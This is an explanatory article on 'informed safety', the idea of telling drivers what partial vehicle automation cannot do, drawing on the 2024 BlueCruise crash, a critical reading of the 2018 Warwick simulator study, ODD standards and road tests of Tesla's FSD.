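# Informed safety: telling drivers what vehicle automation cannot do, and whether their trust then fits it

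## What informed safety means

Informed safety is the idea that people who drive partly automated cars should know what the automation cannot do, and why, so that they trust it about as much as it deserves. Researchers at the University of Warwick in England proposed it in 2018. The problem it addresses is older than automated cars. People who work with autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers rely too heavily on some automatic systems and leave other, good ones switched off.

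A crash in Texas involved the kind of limit a driver would need to know about. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, when it hit a stationary Honda in the same lane at 74.7 mph. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation had braked or steered. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford had designed the car's adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. Few owners can have known this. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid needless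 braking in fast traffic.

The speed limit on that stretch was 70 mph, so a law-abiding driver could easily have been above the threshold. Ford warned in the owner's manual that the cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but did not mention what happens at 65 mph. Someone who had read every page would still not have known. (The car also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these.)

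Knowing the automation's limits might not have saved anyone that night. The driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds of the last five before the crash, which the NTSB attributed to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, stemming from overreliance on the automation. The knowledge could have helped only by giving him a reason to watch the road earlier.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, define informed safety as informing the driver about "the safety limits of the automated system and its intention", where "intention" means what the system is about to do next. The driver can receive this information before the drive, during it, or both. They add that the driver must learn something of how the system works as well as the rules for using it. The purpose is to bring trust to the right level, which means lowering it if the driver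 is overconfident. An earlier chapter by the same four researchers, *Calibrating trust to increase the use of automated systems in a vehicle* (2016), treats trust as something that changes with experience and that outside intervention can adjust. In the 2018 paper, they tested one such intervention in a driving simulator, where trust rose after participants heard what the car could not do.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

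What a driver needs to know depends on whether the driver or the system is supposed to be driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. BlueCruise is Level 2, or driver assistance, which means the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises throughout, watching for hazards and for failures of the automation. At Level 3 and above, called automated driving, the system does the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather and traffic conditions it was designed for. A Level 3 system may still prompt the driver to take over, but a Level 4 system has to manage without that help as long as it stays inside its ODD.

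The levels are a poor guide to how well a car drives. The newsletter article *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that an advanced Level 2 car might be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi, yet remain Level 2 because its manufacturer holds a human supervisor responsible. Drivers therefore cannot work out their duties by watching the car perform, and somebody has to explain them. A Level 2 driver needs to know which hazards the car may miss without any warning, while a Level 3 driver needs above all to know when a request to take over may come and what to do about it.

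### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of this field takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on automation in general. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Khastgir and colleagues add that this attitude depends on history, since what people already know about a system affects how they regard it.

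Trust in this sense is separate from reliance, which is whether the driver leaves the task to the system or steps in. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A driver may trust the cruise control but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because the traffic is exhausting. Informing drivers acts on their beliefs, the first step in this model, so it may not change what they do.

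In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the two typical errors misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when it isn't fit for the job. Overtrust, meaning more trust than the system's capability warrants, encourages it. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have done the job, and it tends to follow from undertrust. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits. In a car, misuse can make a journey more dangerous than driving by hand, while disuse means the driver misses a benefit of the automation.

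The remedy for both is calibration. Muir, who studied operators of industrial plant, described it in 1994 as adjusting trust to correspond to an objective measure of trustworthiness. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and undertrust below. They tell designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Walker, Forster and colleagues complain in *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) that some researchers still try to maximise trust whatever the technology.

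A driver's trust can match the car's capability on average and still be well off at a particular moment. Below 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control could slow for a stopped car if the sensors identified it as a hazard, but above 65 it would not. A driver whose trust stayed the same as the car passed 65 went from roughly right to overtrusting within a second or two, and nothing in the car's behaviour marked the change. That driver's trust lacked resolution, which is how strongly trust changes when capability changes, between systems or between situations. A single figure for "trust in BlueCruise" would not show this problem.

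### What the driver knows, and from where

A driver's trust is based on a mental model, the driver's own picture of how the system works and what it will do. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) summarise Muir's account, in which trust in automation begins with an accurate model that lets the operator understand and predict the system.

Drivers can build that mental model to some extent simply by driving. But Walker and colleagues argue that the range of situations a driver has met is a better measure of experience than distance covered. They also cite evidence that limits drivers have read about but never meet on the road disappear from their mental model. Stopped cars in the middle lane of a motorway are rare, so an owner might use BlueCruise for years without coming across one and see every uneventful trip as further proof that the car can cope.

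Khastgir and colleagues therefore divide a driver's knowledge by source into static and dynamic. Static knowledge is an understanding of what the system is for, how it works and where it fails. The driver gets it before setting off, as from an owner's manual, though Khastgir and colleagues want a higher-level explanation than manuals usually give. Dynamic knowledge comes during the drive and covers the system's current state, its health and what it will do next. The Ford's instrument panel provides a little of it by showing different icons for hands-free and hands-required operation. What a driver learns from the display on one trip becomes static knowledge on the next.

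Drivers also bring beliefs to the first use that they picked up from friends, news stories and advertising without trying to learn about the system. These beliefs compete with static knowledge. Buyers expect a car to do what the marketing promised, so a careless advertisement can cause overtrust before the first drive. Correcting that overtrust later takes mental effort, as does correcting inaccurate information from a briefing or manual. A confident but wrong account of a system's limits could leave a driver worse off than an admission that nobody has tested those limits.

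The Warwick group also distinguishes two kinds of trust. *Trust in the system* is trust that the system can do what it is supposed to do. *Trust with the system* is awareness of its limits and the ability to adapt one's use to them. The group explained the difference to participants using the example of a mobile phone. A buyer who believes the advertised features has trust in the phone, while one who has learned that calls drop in the bedroom, and so makes them from the kitchen, has trust with it. For the Ford, trust in the system would be confidence that it holds its lane and its distance, and trust with it would include watching the road more closely above 65 mph.

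The second notion is useful, but "trust" is an awkward name for it. In Lee and See's terms, it combines a belief about limits with a capacity to act on that belief, and neither is an attitude. A driver could score high on it while thinking rather poorly of the car. Khastgir and colleagues expected static knowledge to contribute less to trust with the system than to trust in it. They reasoned that drivers need information about what the car is currently doing to adapt to its limits in the moment.

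### Rules, explanations and good failures

The demand that drivers learn how a system works, as well as where it fails, comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who in 1983 distinguished three ways in which people control machinery. In skill-based behaviour, they rely on practice and intuition. In rule-based behaviour, they match a familiar situation to a stored rule. In knowledge-based behaviour, which they use when no rule fits, they reason from their understanding of the system.

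Khastgir and colleagues illustrate the difference with fog. The rule "The automated system will not work in fog" is easy to teach but covers only fog. Their participants instead heard an explanation that the car relies on a camera, which recognises objects less well as visibility drops and, unlike a human driver, has no wipers or sunglasses. From that, a listener can work out that heavy rain or snow may also cause trouble, and so may a pale lorry against a bright sky, as in a Tesla crash that the script mentioned.

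Ford's limit shows what an explanation adds to a rule. Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving. A driver who understands this can distinguish following a car as it brakes to a halt from coming upon one that stopped long before, a difference the 65 mph rule alone obscures. But drivers also need the rule for thresholds like 65 mph, because Ford's engineers chose that number and drivers could not work it out from understanding radar and cameras.

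Reasoning is also slow, and a car at 75 mph covers more than 30 metres every second. Lee and See note that people, even experts, seldom make conscious calculations when they decide. An explanation therefore helps mainly in advance, when the driver is deciding whether to switch the system on and what to look out for.

In the Warwick account, telling drivers about a system's faults can help trust because a "good failure", one that the driver can predict and prepare for, should do trust little harm. Lee and See's review supports this. In the experiments it covers, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant one. When a fault was permanent, trust fell until the operators understood it and learned to work around it. A built-in sensor limit is a permanent fault, and telling the driver about it at the outset is an attempt to avoid that initial fall in trust.

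Much of that evidence comes from simulated industrial plants, where an operator who knows about a constant error has time to compensate for it, whereas a driver may get only one chance. Lee and See cite in support a finding that people keep relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. This reliance is sensible when people can manage the fault, but it could be overtrust when the fault requires a reaction within two seconds.

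### From calibrated trust to staying within limits

Khastgir broadened the idea in a later essay, *From absolute safety to informed safety*. He argues that absolute safety, meaning zero possibility of injury from any cause, is a myth because a vehicle may meet an unbounded number of situations in its lifetime. A more realistic goal is for manufacturers to define accurately what the vehicle can and cannot handle. Safe deployment then requires both a safe product and safe use of it. Informed safety here means that drivers know the boundaries and can keep the vehicle within both its limits of safe operation and its ODD. A motorway system's ODD might be four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions.

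This moves the test of success from the driver's attitude to where and how the vehicle is driven. It also ties the psychology to engineering, since nobody can inform a driver about a boundary that the maker has described only vaguely. Khastgir is right to name the two kinds of limit separately. Ford had approved the stretch of Interstate 10 in San Antonio for hands-free BlueCruise, which works up to 80 mph, and the car was within the permitted conditions for road and speed. The limit that mattered applied within those conditions, so a driver who knew only the ODD would not have known about it.

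### Who informs, and in what order

The manufacturer is the obvious source of information, since it made the design choices, and the dealer is the person the buyer meets. Khastgir and colleagues think that both rarely inform drivers well, and they take it as well known that people do not read manuals. They suggest virtual tours of the car at the dealership, short videos and voice assistants, and say that each would need testing. A showroom briefing also misses anyone who borrows the car or buys it second-hand. Trainers can explain more. Lee and See recommend teaching operators a system's expected reliability, the mechanisms behind its behaviour and its intended use. Regulators and standards bodies can require makers to describe limits in common terms, which Khastgir stresses in his essay.

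The NTSB is sceptical about how much of this burden drivers should carry. BlueCruise let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the posted limit, which left them to judge the risk while allowing for the weaknesses of emergency braking. The NTSB wrote that expecting drivers to understand those weaknesses while making that judgement "is not an effective safety strategy". It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines under which manufacturers would, among other things, set maximum speeds for such systems based on what they can do. Drivers don't need to be well informed about a limit that the manufacturer can remove or the car can enforce, so the case for informed safety is strongest for the limits that remain.

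Informed safety has to start with testing, because a driver cannot learn a limit that nobody has found. The next step is to measure what drivers trust the system to do and compare that with the test results, situation by situation, to see which drivers need to be told what. Drivers can be given specific information, before and during the drive, only after these two steps. The last step is to observe how drivers use that information on the road, since a driver can answer a trust questionnaire correctly and still look at the navigation screen instead of the road.

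## The Warwick experiment that introduced the concept

Khastgir and colleagues went through these steps on a small scale in their 2018 experiment. They programmed the car's limits into a driving simulator, so they did not have to discover them. People rode in the simulated car, heard about its weaknesses and rode in it again. The researchers compared how much people trusted the car and how often they stopped it. They wanted to know whether static knowledge changes trust in the system, and whether the system's capability still affects that trust once people have the knowledge.

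### Two rides around the campus

The researchers recruited 56 people with full UK driving licences, 40 of them men, with an average age of 36. Eight did not finish because of simulator sickness or technical trouble. The other 48 each took two simulated rides in the cab of a Land Rover Evoque set inside a cylindrical screen. The car drove itself around a photorealistic copy of the Warwick campus at 10 to 30 mph. A ride lasted about ten minutes if nothing went wrong.

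The car was nominally Level 4, so participants sat in the front passenger seat with a stop button in their hands and no other controls. Pressing the button applied the emergency brakes, and pressing it again let the car carry on. Independent safety experts chose five hazardous events for the rides, partly according to what the simulator could reproduce:

- a pedestrian changes direction and steps in front of the car
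- the car accelerates towards a roundabout when it should brake
- another vehicle suddenly crosses the car's path from a side lane
- the car joins a roundabout although a vehicle already on it has right of way
- in fog or rain, the car fails to detect traffic lights in time.

The low capability version of the car could handle one of the five situations, so the passenger had to stop it for the other four. The high capability version could handle four. A real Level 4 system has to work without a passenger stepping in, and the participants' job was closer to supervising a prototype than to driving their own Ford with BlueCruise.

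Of the 48 people, 21 rode in the low capability car both times and 12 in the high capability car both times. These two groups knew nothing about the car on their first ride and heard a briefing before the second. The remaining 15, the control group, got no briefing. They rode in both versions, eight starting with the low and seven with the high, and the researchers told them only that the two control systems came from different suppliers.

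A simulated crash hurts nobody, so the team used points to make participants care. Participants earned one point for every second in automated mode and 200 for stopping the car when it would have failed. They lost 200 points for stopping it unnecessarily. A crash took away 10,000 points and ended the ride.

The scoring favours pressing the button even when a failure is unlikely. Suppose a participant thinks there is a probability *p* that the car will fail at the next junction. Pressing the button earns 400*p* − 200 points on average, while waiting earns −10,000*p*. Pressing is better whenever *p* exceeds 200/10,400, or about 2%, so a participant trying to maximise points would stop the car even if they were 97% sure it would handle the junction.

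The briefing was an illustrated script that three human factors experts had reviewed. Besides the passage on cameras in fog, participants heard that the supplier had saved money by fitting a single low-quality camera with a narrow field of view, and that the engineers who program the rules of the road can make mistakes. The script also explained that a human driver knows a pedestrian waiting at a zebra crossing has priority, while the camera system detects only a pedestrian whose intentions are unknown. It made a similar point about priority at roundabouts.

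Two features of this script matter for the results. Its examples (bad weather, pedestrians, roundabouts) were close to the events the listener was about to encounter, and no manual or dealer can match a briefing so well to the next ten minutes of driving. The researcher also advised caution but added that previous test results had been "extremely positive". That reassurance did not describe a limit of the system and could have raised trust by itself.

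After each ride, participants rated their trust "in" the system and their trust "with" the system, each by drawing a line across a 100 mm box that ran from very low (0) to very high (100). The team wrote its own scales because the established questionnaire does not separate the two kinds of trust.

### What changed after the briefing

| Average per person | Low capability, before | Low capability, after | High capability, before | High capability, after |
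|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (0–100) | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Trust with the system (0–100) | 49.2 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 59.7 |
| Accidents per ride | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.58 or 0.50 | 0.42 |
| False presses per ride | 0.476 | 2.67 | 1.73 or 2.41 | 1.36 or 1.67 |

Trust in the system rose in both groups, and the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000002). In the low capability group, 19 of the 21 participants gave a higher rating the second time. Trust with the system also rose on average, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), which fits the team's prediction.

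All 21 people in the low capability group had an accident on their first ride, but eight did on their second. An accident could be a collision or running a traffic light. This drop is the experiment's most encouraging result, and it is statistically significant (p = 0.000014). Most of the accidents happened because participants saw the problem but pressed the button too late, leaving the car too little distance to stop.

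The team called it a false press when a participant stopped the car in a situation it would have handled. The 21 participants in the low capability group made 10 false presses in total before the briefing and 56 after it, a significant increase.

The high capability group's results are harder to interpret because the paper contains two sets of averages for it. For false presses, the lower averages, 1.73 on the first ride and 1.36 on the second, leave out one outlier from each ride, while the higher ones, 2.41 and 1.67, include everyone. (The two sets are consistent if the outliers were ten presses and five.) The fall between rides is not significant when everyone is included. For accidents on the first ride, the text and chart have an average of 0.58 but the significance test has 0.50, and the paper doesn't explain why. These averages correspond to seven or six of the twelve people crashing.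 Five crashed on the second ride in either version, so the briefing made no detectable difference to this group's safety.

Some people also did worse on the second ride, which the average does not show. If the figure of 0.50 is right, the published test result (t = 0.321) is possible only if five people crashed on the first ride alone, four on the second ride alone and one on both. Four of the twelve would then have avoided a crash when they knew nothing about the car, but crashed after hearing about its limits.

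### Whether trust was calibrated

Khastgir and colleagues conclude that the briefing helped participants calibrate their trust. A rise in trust alone cannot show this. Yet much research still relies on a single overall rating of trust, according to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explaining AI systems to lay users.

Before the briefing, participants' trust in the better car was 21.8 points higher than in the other. Afterwards the gap was 5.1 points, although the better car still handled four times as many of the hazards. The Warwick team regard this as encouraging because it suggests that people can trust different systems to a similar degree if they know what each can really do. But in Lee and See's scheme, people who know that one car is much worse should trust it less, so the ratings had less resolution after the briefing than before.

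Comparing the trust ratings with the share of hazards each version of the car could handle, 20% for low capability and 80% for high, calls for caution because the two measure different things. Trust in the high capability car rose from 54.2 to 70.5, closer to 80, while trust in the low capability car rose from 32.4 to 65.4, further from 20. Subtracting the share from the rating would make excess trust in the low capability car appear to grow from 12 points to 45.

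That subtraction isn't valid, because the scales measure different things. A participant who drew a line two-thirds of the way across the box wasn't predicting that the car would handle two-thirds of hazards, or asked to. The 20% also depends on which five events the experts picked, and the same car could have scored 60% on easier ones. A passenger might also reasonably give the car credit for driving without incident for most of the ten minutes.

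This objection does not apply to the direction of the change. The low capability car was the same on both rides, and most of what participants heard about it was bad, yet their trust in it doubled. The increase counts as calibration only if the first trust score, 32.4, was too low, which is hard to believe when each of the car's passengers had just been in an accident in it.

One explanation is how the researchers described trust to participants, using the phrases "as advertised to you" and "what it says on the box". On the first ride, participants had no such description of the car. By the second, they knew that the camera was poor and might fail in fog, so a car that failed in fog did what the researchers had said it would. After the briefing, both cars matched their descriptions, so similar ratings would be reasonable. In that case, the ratings reflect the honesty of the description, and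 a driver can find a description honest and still rely on the car too much.

More charitably, participants may have rated the car and themselves together. After the briefing, 38% of rides in the low capability car and 42% in the high capability car ended in an accident, so car and passenger together did about equally well in both cases, and similar trust would be accurate. But trust with the system, which is supposed to cover working around the car's limits, did not change significantly. Ratings of 65 and 70 also seem high when about two in five rides ended in an accident.

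The statistics do not settle whether informed participants' trust still depended on the system's capability. Khastgir and colleagues tested whether the briefing raised trust by different amounts in the two groups, got p = 0.059, and concluded that capability had no effect on trust once people were informed. But narrowly missing significance in a sample of 33 is weak evidence of no effect. The test also compared how much trust rose, whereas the conclusion is about the level of trust after the briefing. The claim that the briefing destroyed resolution rests on the same inconclusive test, because the gap between the groups could shrink only if their trust rose by different amounts.

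The team also point out that individual ratings were closer together after the briefing, and suggest that this could reflect appropriate calibration. It means that participants agreed with one another more, but they could have agreed on the wrong level of trust.

### What else could have produced the results

Participants always heard the script after they had ridden the route once and met some of the hazards, and everyone in the low capability group had just been in an accident. They might have done better on a second ride without any briefing. The order may also have affected the trust ratings, which participants gave straight after each ride. In the low capability group, all 21 first ratings followed an accident, but only eight of the second ratings did. Some of the 33-point increase in trust may reflect the fact that fewer participants had just crashed.

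The counts of false presses are hard to compare between rides because a crash ended the ride. Nobody in the low capability group finished the first ride, while 13 finished the second and so had more time to press the button needlessly. The team reports presses per ride, not per minute, so the true size of the increase is unknown. Some of the increase is probably real. The low capability car could handle only one of the five hazards, so most of the 2.67 false presses per ride must have come when nothing was wrong, unless people pressed repeatedly at the same spot.

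Khastgir and colleagues treat a false press as a sign of distrust, so their results appear to show trust collapsing in participants whose reported trust had doubled. They suggest that the low capability group had more information than it could process. The points scheme offers a simpler explanation. When a 2% chance of failure justifies stopping, a person can think quite well of the car and still press often, especially after hearing a list of things that might go wrong. Distinguishing this caution from a real ability to spot failures would also require the number of correct stops, which the team do not report.

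The team answers the worry about practice mainly with the control group, whose members also took two rides. Their trust in the system did not rise from the first ride to the second (p = 0.751), which makes it less likely that people come to trust any automated car more on a second ride. But control participants believed that the second ride used another supplier's system, so they had little reason to apply what they had learned. The result therefore does not show what happens when people ride twice in the same car without a briefing. The paper also gives no accident or false press figures for the control group, so there is no control figure to compare with the fall in accidents.

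The control group showed no sign of trusting the better version of the car more (p = 0.89). Its 15 members tried both versions, half of them in each order, so greater trust in the better one would have made ratings rise in one half and fall in the other. Yet among the uninformed participants in the main groups, trust was 21.8 points higher for the better car. The control group may have been too small to reveal the difference, or part of the 21.8 points may have come from which people happened to be assigned to each group. Groups of 12, 15 and 21 are small for the conclusions drawn from them.

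The experiment also did not test whether an explanation works better than a rule. Two earlier teams, Helldin and colleagues in 2013 and Hergeth and colleagues in 2017, had given drivers some information about system boundaries and got different results. The Warwick researchers attributed this to the earlier drivers not learning how the system worked. They may be right, but no group in their experiment heard the rules alone.

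### What the authors concede

The fall in accidents is the best argument for informed safety here, even without a proper comparison. A passenger who stops the car in time is safer whatever their trust score, and 13 people in the low capability group avoided an accident who had all failed to do so before. But 13 of the 33 informed participants still crashed, even though they had a finger near the button, had nothing else to do and had just been warned about what might go wrong. A Level 2 driver on an empty motorway, months after reading the manual, is in a much weaker position.

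Khastgir and colleagues never expected static knowledge to be enough. Participants had no indication of what the car had detected or would do next, and some complained about it. One wrote "warnings from the car missing", and another managed to adapt to the system but found it "discomforting", with near misses and close calls. The researchers think real-time information would reduce both the false presses and the late stops. That makes sense for the late stops, because a person who knows that a camera may miss a traffic light still has to guess whether it has missed the one ahead.

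They also write that giving drivers a great deal of information does not make a system with very low capability an appropriate solution. They think carmakers should build systems that are as capable as possible and use drivers' knowledge to make up for the limits that remain. But their stated reason for providing that knowledge, "to ensure high trust in the system", is less careful, because Lee and See warn designers against that aim.

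### Follow-ups and replications

A smaller simulator study supports the worry about overload. *Effect of Knowledge of Automation Capability on Trust and Workload* (2019) reports an exploratory experiment with 15 people, again divided between a low and a high capability system. Telling them about the system's capability raised both their trust and their workload, though workload rose less with the better system. This makes sense, because people told about more possible failures have more to watch for. The study came from the same grant and Warwick centre, so it is not an independent replication, and 15 people in two groups are too few to establish the size of either effect.

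In 2018 the team promised experiments combining static and dynamic knowledge. By the end of 2026, no such experiment seems to have appeared, and nobody else seems to have directly replicated the original. Khastgir's doctoral thesis, *Testing automated driving systems to calibrate drivers’ trust*, presents the briefing as a method of calibrating trust, then addresses the engineering problem of finding test scenarios that expose a system's limits.

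Stewart Birrell, one of the original authors, also co-wrote the study closest to the missing experiment, *Investigating what level of visual information inspires trust in a user* (Ma, Morris and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked 30 people to watch ten dashboard-camera videos of ordinary British driving and imagine being in an automated car. A third had no display, a third saw road signs and what the car could detect, and the rest also saw what it would do next. On a scale with a maximum of 140, this last group averaged about 105 and the other two about 92 and 91.

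The result suggests that people like to know a car's intentions, but it does not show whether their trust matched the car's abilities, because Ma and colleagues deliberately left out near misses and accidents, and the imaginary car was equally capable in all three groups. Their significance test also does not show that other people would react in the same way. The published totals for each video reproduce the test's result exactly, which means that it compared ten videos per group rather than ten people.

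Birrell has worked on several related studies since. Oliveira, Burns and colleagues compared screens that showed hazards and the car's intended path in *The influence of system transparency on trust*. For *Driver State Monitoring*, Perello-March, Burns and colleagues put 27 people in a simulator to study their physiological responses and trust in traffic of varying complexity. *The interface challenge for partially automated vehicles*, a two-part experiment at Warwick with Jaguar Land Rover, tracked how 44 people's trust, workload and use of on-screen information changed as they got used to a partly automated car. None of these studies was designed to repeat the 2018 comparison of informed and uninformed riders.

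*Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), a simulator study from outside this group, found evidence that trust can follow capability. Participants completed 16 trials each and trusted the more reliable system more, though they were also less aware of the situation around them when using it. The repeated trials may matter, since Warwick participants had at most ten minutes, and often less, with a car before they rated it.

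The 2018 experiment has had more influence than its evidence on calibration justifies. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites it, along with older work, for the claim that people who know a system's limits largely keep their trust when it makes errors, because that trust is appropriately calibrated. In the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, Warwick submitted the paper by Khastgir and colleagues as evidence that informing users can improve calibration. The university added that an SAE working group was using the approach and that the approach was informing British and international standards. Coventry University, where Birrell had moved, submitted the same paper but claimed only what the ratings support, which is that knowledge about a system increases trust even when it includes the system's limitations.

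## Establishing what a system can and cannot do

The Warwick researchers programmed their car's failures themselves, but the maker of a real car has to discover most of its limits before anyone can tell drivers about them. Engineers first describe the conditions in which the system should work, then analyse what could go wrong there and test the car in particular situations.

### Specifying the conditions

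The British PAS 1883 (2020) and the international ISO 34503 (2023) give engineers a common vocabulary for describing an ODD. Khastgir was the technical author of both. The standards sort operating conditions into scenery (road type, lanes, junctions, tunnels), environmental conditions (rain, fog, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own speed). An engineer states what the system can accept for each attribute. "Motorways in good weather" then becomes a number of lanes, a maximum rainfall in millimetres per hour and a minimum visibility in metres.

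Khastgir wanted a standard list of attributes because manufacturers' definitions were vague and varied hugely, which made it harder to evaluate a system and to inform its users. He admits that measuring some of the attributes still needs research. Few drivers could judge an attribute such as rainfall in millimetres per hour.

An ODD also describes only what the designers intended, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report on low-speed automated vehicles by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA for the UK transport department. The report proposes a second description, the target operating domain, which names the actual routes or areas where the vehicle will run. Under this scheme, a company could not test a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then put it on a route in Milton Keynes. The report argues that roads vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals to be practicable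 in the foreseeable future.

Tesla's owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* says drivers can use the system of that name (FSD) on "any type of roadway". Tesla can offer this because FSD is driver assistance, so a human supervisor must handle whatever the testing missed. But drivers can then learn almost nothing about the system's limits from the type of road.

### Analysing hazards

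ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed sensor or a software crash. Engineers consider what each malfunction would do in various driving situations, then rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how many drivers could keep control. A hazard that fewer than 90% of drivers could control gets the worst rating for controllability. Engineers therefore already take into account what drivers know, at least as an assumption.

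ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour when nothing has broken. The Ford in San Antonio is an example, since its cruise control was designed not to respond to the stationary car. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as fog or low sun, that expose a weakness in the sensors or software. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the system usually works.

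This second analysis produces most of what is worth teaching before a drive, because it identifies conditions that drivers can prepare for, such as fog. They can hardly prepare for a broken wire, so a warning light is a better way to tell them about it.

### Testing by scenario

Distance driven is a poor guide to a system's limits. Khastgir cites estimates that proving automated vehicles safer than human drivers would take more than 11 billion miles of driving, and objects that miles on deserted roads would show little about how a vehicle would perform in central London. In scenario-based testing, engineers take a situation, such as approaching a red light in fog, and vary the speed, the visibility, the position of the light and the surrounding traffic. Ten values for each of six variables make a million combinations, so testers can run only a sample. HORIBA MIRA would require evidence that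 the sample is large enough and well spread across foreseeable events.

The company would also count failures that did no harm. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, nobody is in danger, but the test has still revealed a weakness that would not appear in crash statistics.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after more than 18 months of assessment. According to the *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW's own work included over 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, some of it in extreme weather. Nearly 40,000 Teslas had then covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

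A record of no incidents in 24 million kilometres is good, but it does not help a driver who wants to know how safe the system is in fog. The true overall rate could still be as high as one incident per 8 million kilometres (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If 1% of the 24 million kilometres was driven in fog, the same calculation gives an upper limit of one incident per 80,000 kilometres in fog.

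Tesla's own figures don't fill the gap. *Article 39*, its dashboard of FSD safety studies, gives collision rates by class of road, but Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, lighting, traffic density or the complexity of the situation. The RDW cannot always release information that manufacturers consider commercially sensitive, so the people who tested the car may know of limits that its drivers do not.

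### What independent road tests found

Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested FSD on low-speed streets. The group drove about 400 km over three days in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). It published its results that September in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). In the Brussels region, FSD broke the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested, averaging 44 km/h in those sections. It also broke the 20 km/h limit in 42% of the cases examined in residential zones.

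*Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the speed limit on the screen was also wrong in 90% of the 30 km/h zones. In many of them, the car correctly identified the 30 sign and then displayed a limit of 50. On cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists, FSD repeatedly tried to do so, and the supervising driver had to abort the manoeuvre on several occasions. Yet the group also found that FSD was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists.

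This was a small test by a campaigning group that chose low-speed streets, so its percentages do not describe FSD's driving in general. They are still more useful to a driver than a national incident rate because they concern a specific error in a specific place. A driver in Brussels can act on the advice to read the sign and ignore the screen.

Belgium ran an official 5,000 km test before approving FSD. The test was supposed to cover bicycle streets and supplementary signs, according to the industry newsletter EVwire. Either the test missed the problem or the authorities considered it acceptable with a supervising driver.

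*We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes a longer test in Australia, in which University of Queensland researchers used a Tesla Model Y with FSD every day for more than 100 days. They recorded over 500 events in which the driver had to intervene or an important limitation appeared. They intervened at least once on every trip, and more than 90% of the time at time-restricted speed limits, such as those outside schools.

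Zheng does not give the distance driven, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the 500 events. His more important finding is that most of the incidents arose in everyday situations. A list of rare hazards would have left drivers unprepared for ordinary ones, such as a nearby school.

### Three kinds of limit

Conditions outside the ODD are the easiest to explain because the manufacturer has already written them down. Drivers can recognise some of them, such as snow or having left the motorway, but they can't see the edge of a mapped area or tell when rainfall crosses a threshold. The car has to detect those limits itself and either refuse to continue or ask the driver to take over.

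Known weaknesses inside the ODD matter more to a supervising driver, because the system stays on and the road looks ordinary. Makers can tell drivers about these weaknesses. Drivers can easily spot a school sign, and they can see a stopped car on a motorway if they are looking ahead. A wrongly displayed speed limit is harder to catch, because the driver must have noticed the sign and then trust it over the screen. The Belgian report describes the display as "akin to a passenger constantly reassuring the driver" that the limit is 50.

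A maker cannot warn drivers about failures that nobody has found. It can only tell them what it has and has not tested, for instance that it has not tested the system on snow. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf explain in *Considering human/machine interactions* why these failures may also be hard to recognise. Test drivers report the dangerous behaviour they notice and developers correct it, so the behaviour left for ordinary drivers to encounter tends to be difficult to detect or deal with.

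Drivers can discover limits that are specific to one place. On a small bridge in Zheng's neighbourhood, FSD weaved from side to side almost every time it crossed. No manual would list that bridge, but a local driver soon learns to take over there. Zheng's group has started a public archive of such events, which could in principle warn other people.

### From an engineering statement to an instruction

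A limit that engineers have established still needs translating. One of the Warwick car's faults was that it failed to detect traffic lights in time in fog or rain. Suppose that tests of a similar car produce this statement: when visibility is below 100 metres, the camera identifies 95% of red lights by the time the car is 30 metres from the stop line. (The figures are invented.)

The driver first needs a condition they can see through the windscreen. Drivers don't measure visibility, but under Britain's Highway Code they may use fog lights when it is seriously reduced, which means below about 100 metres. "Fog thick enough for fog lights" is therefore close to the engineers' threshold and familiar to British drivers.

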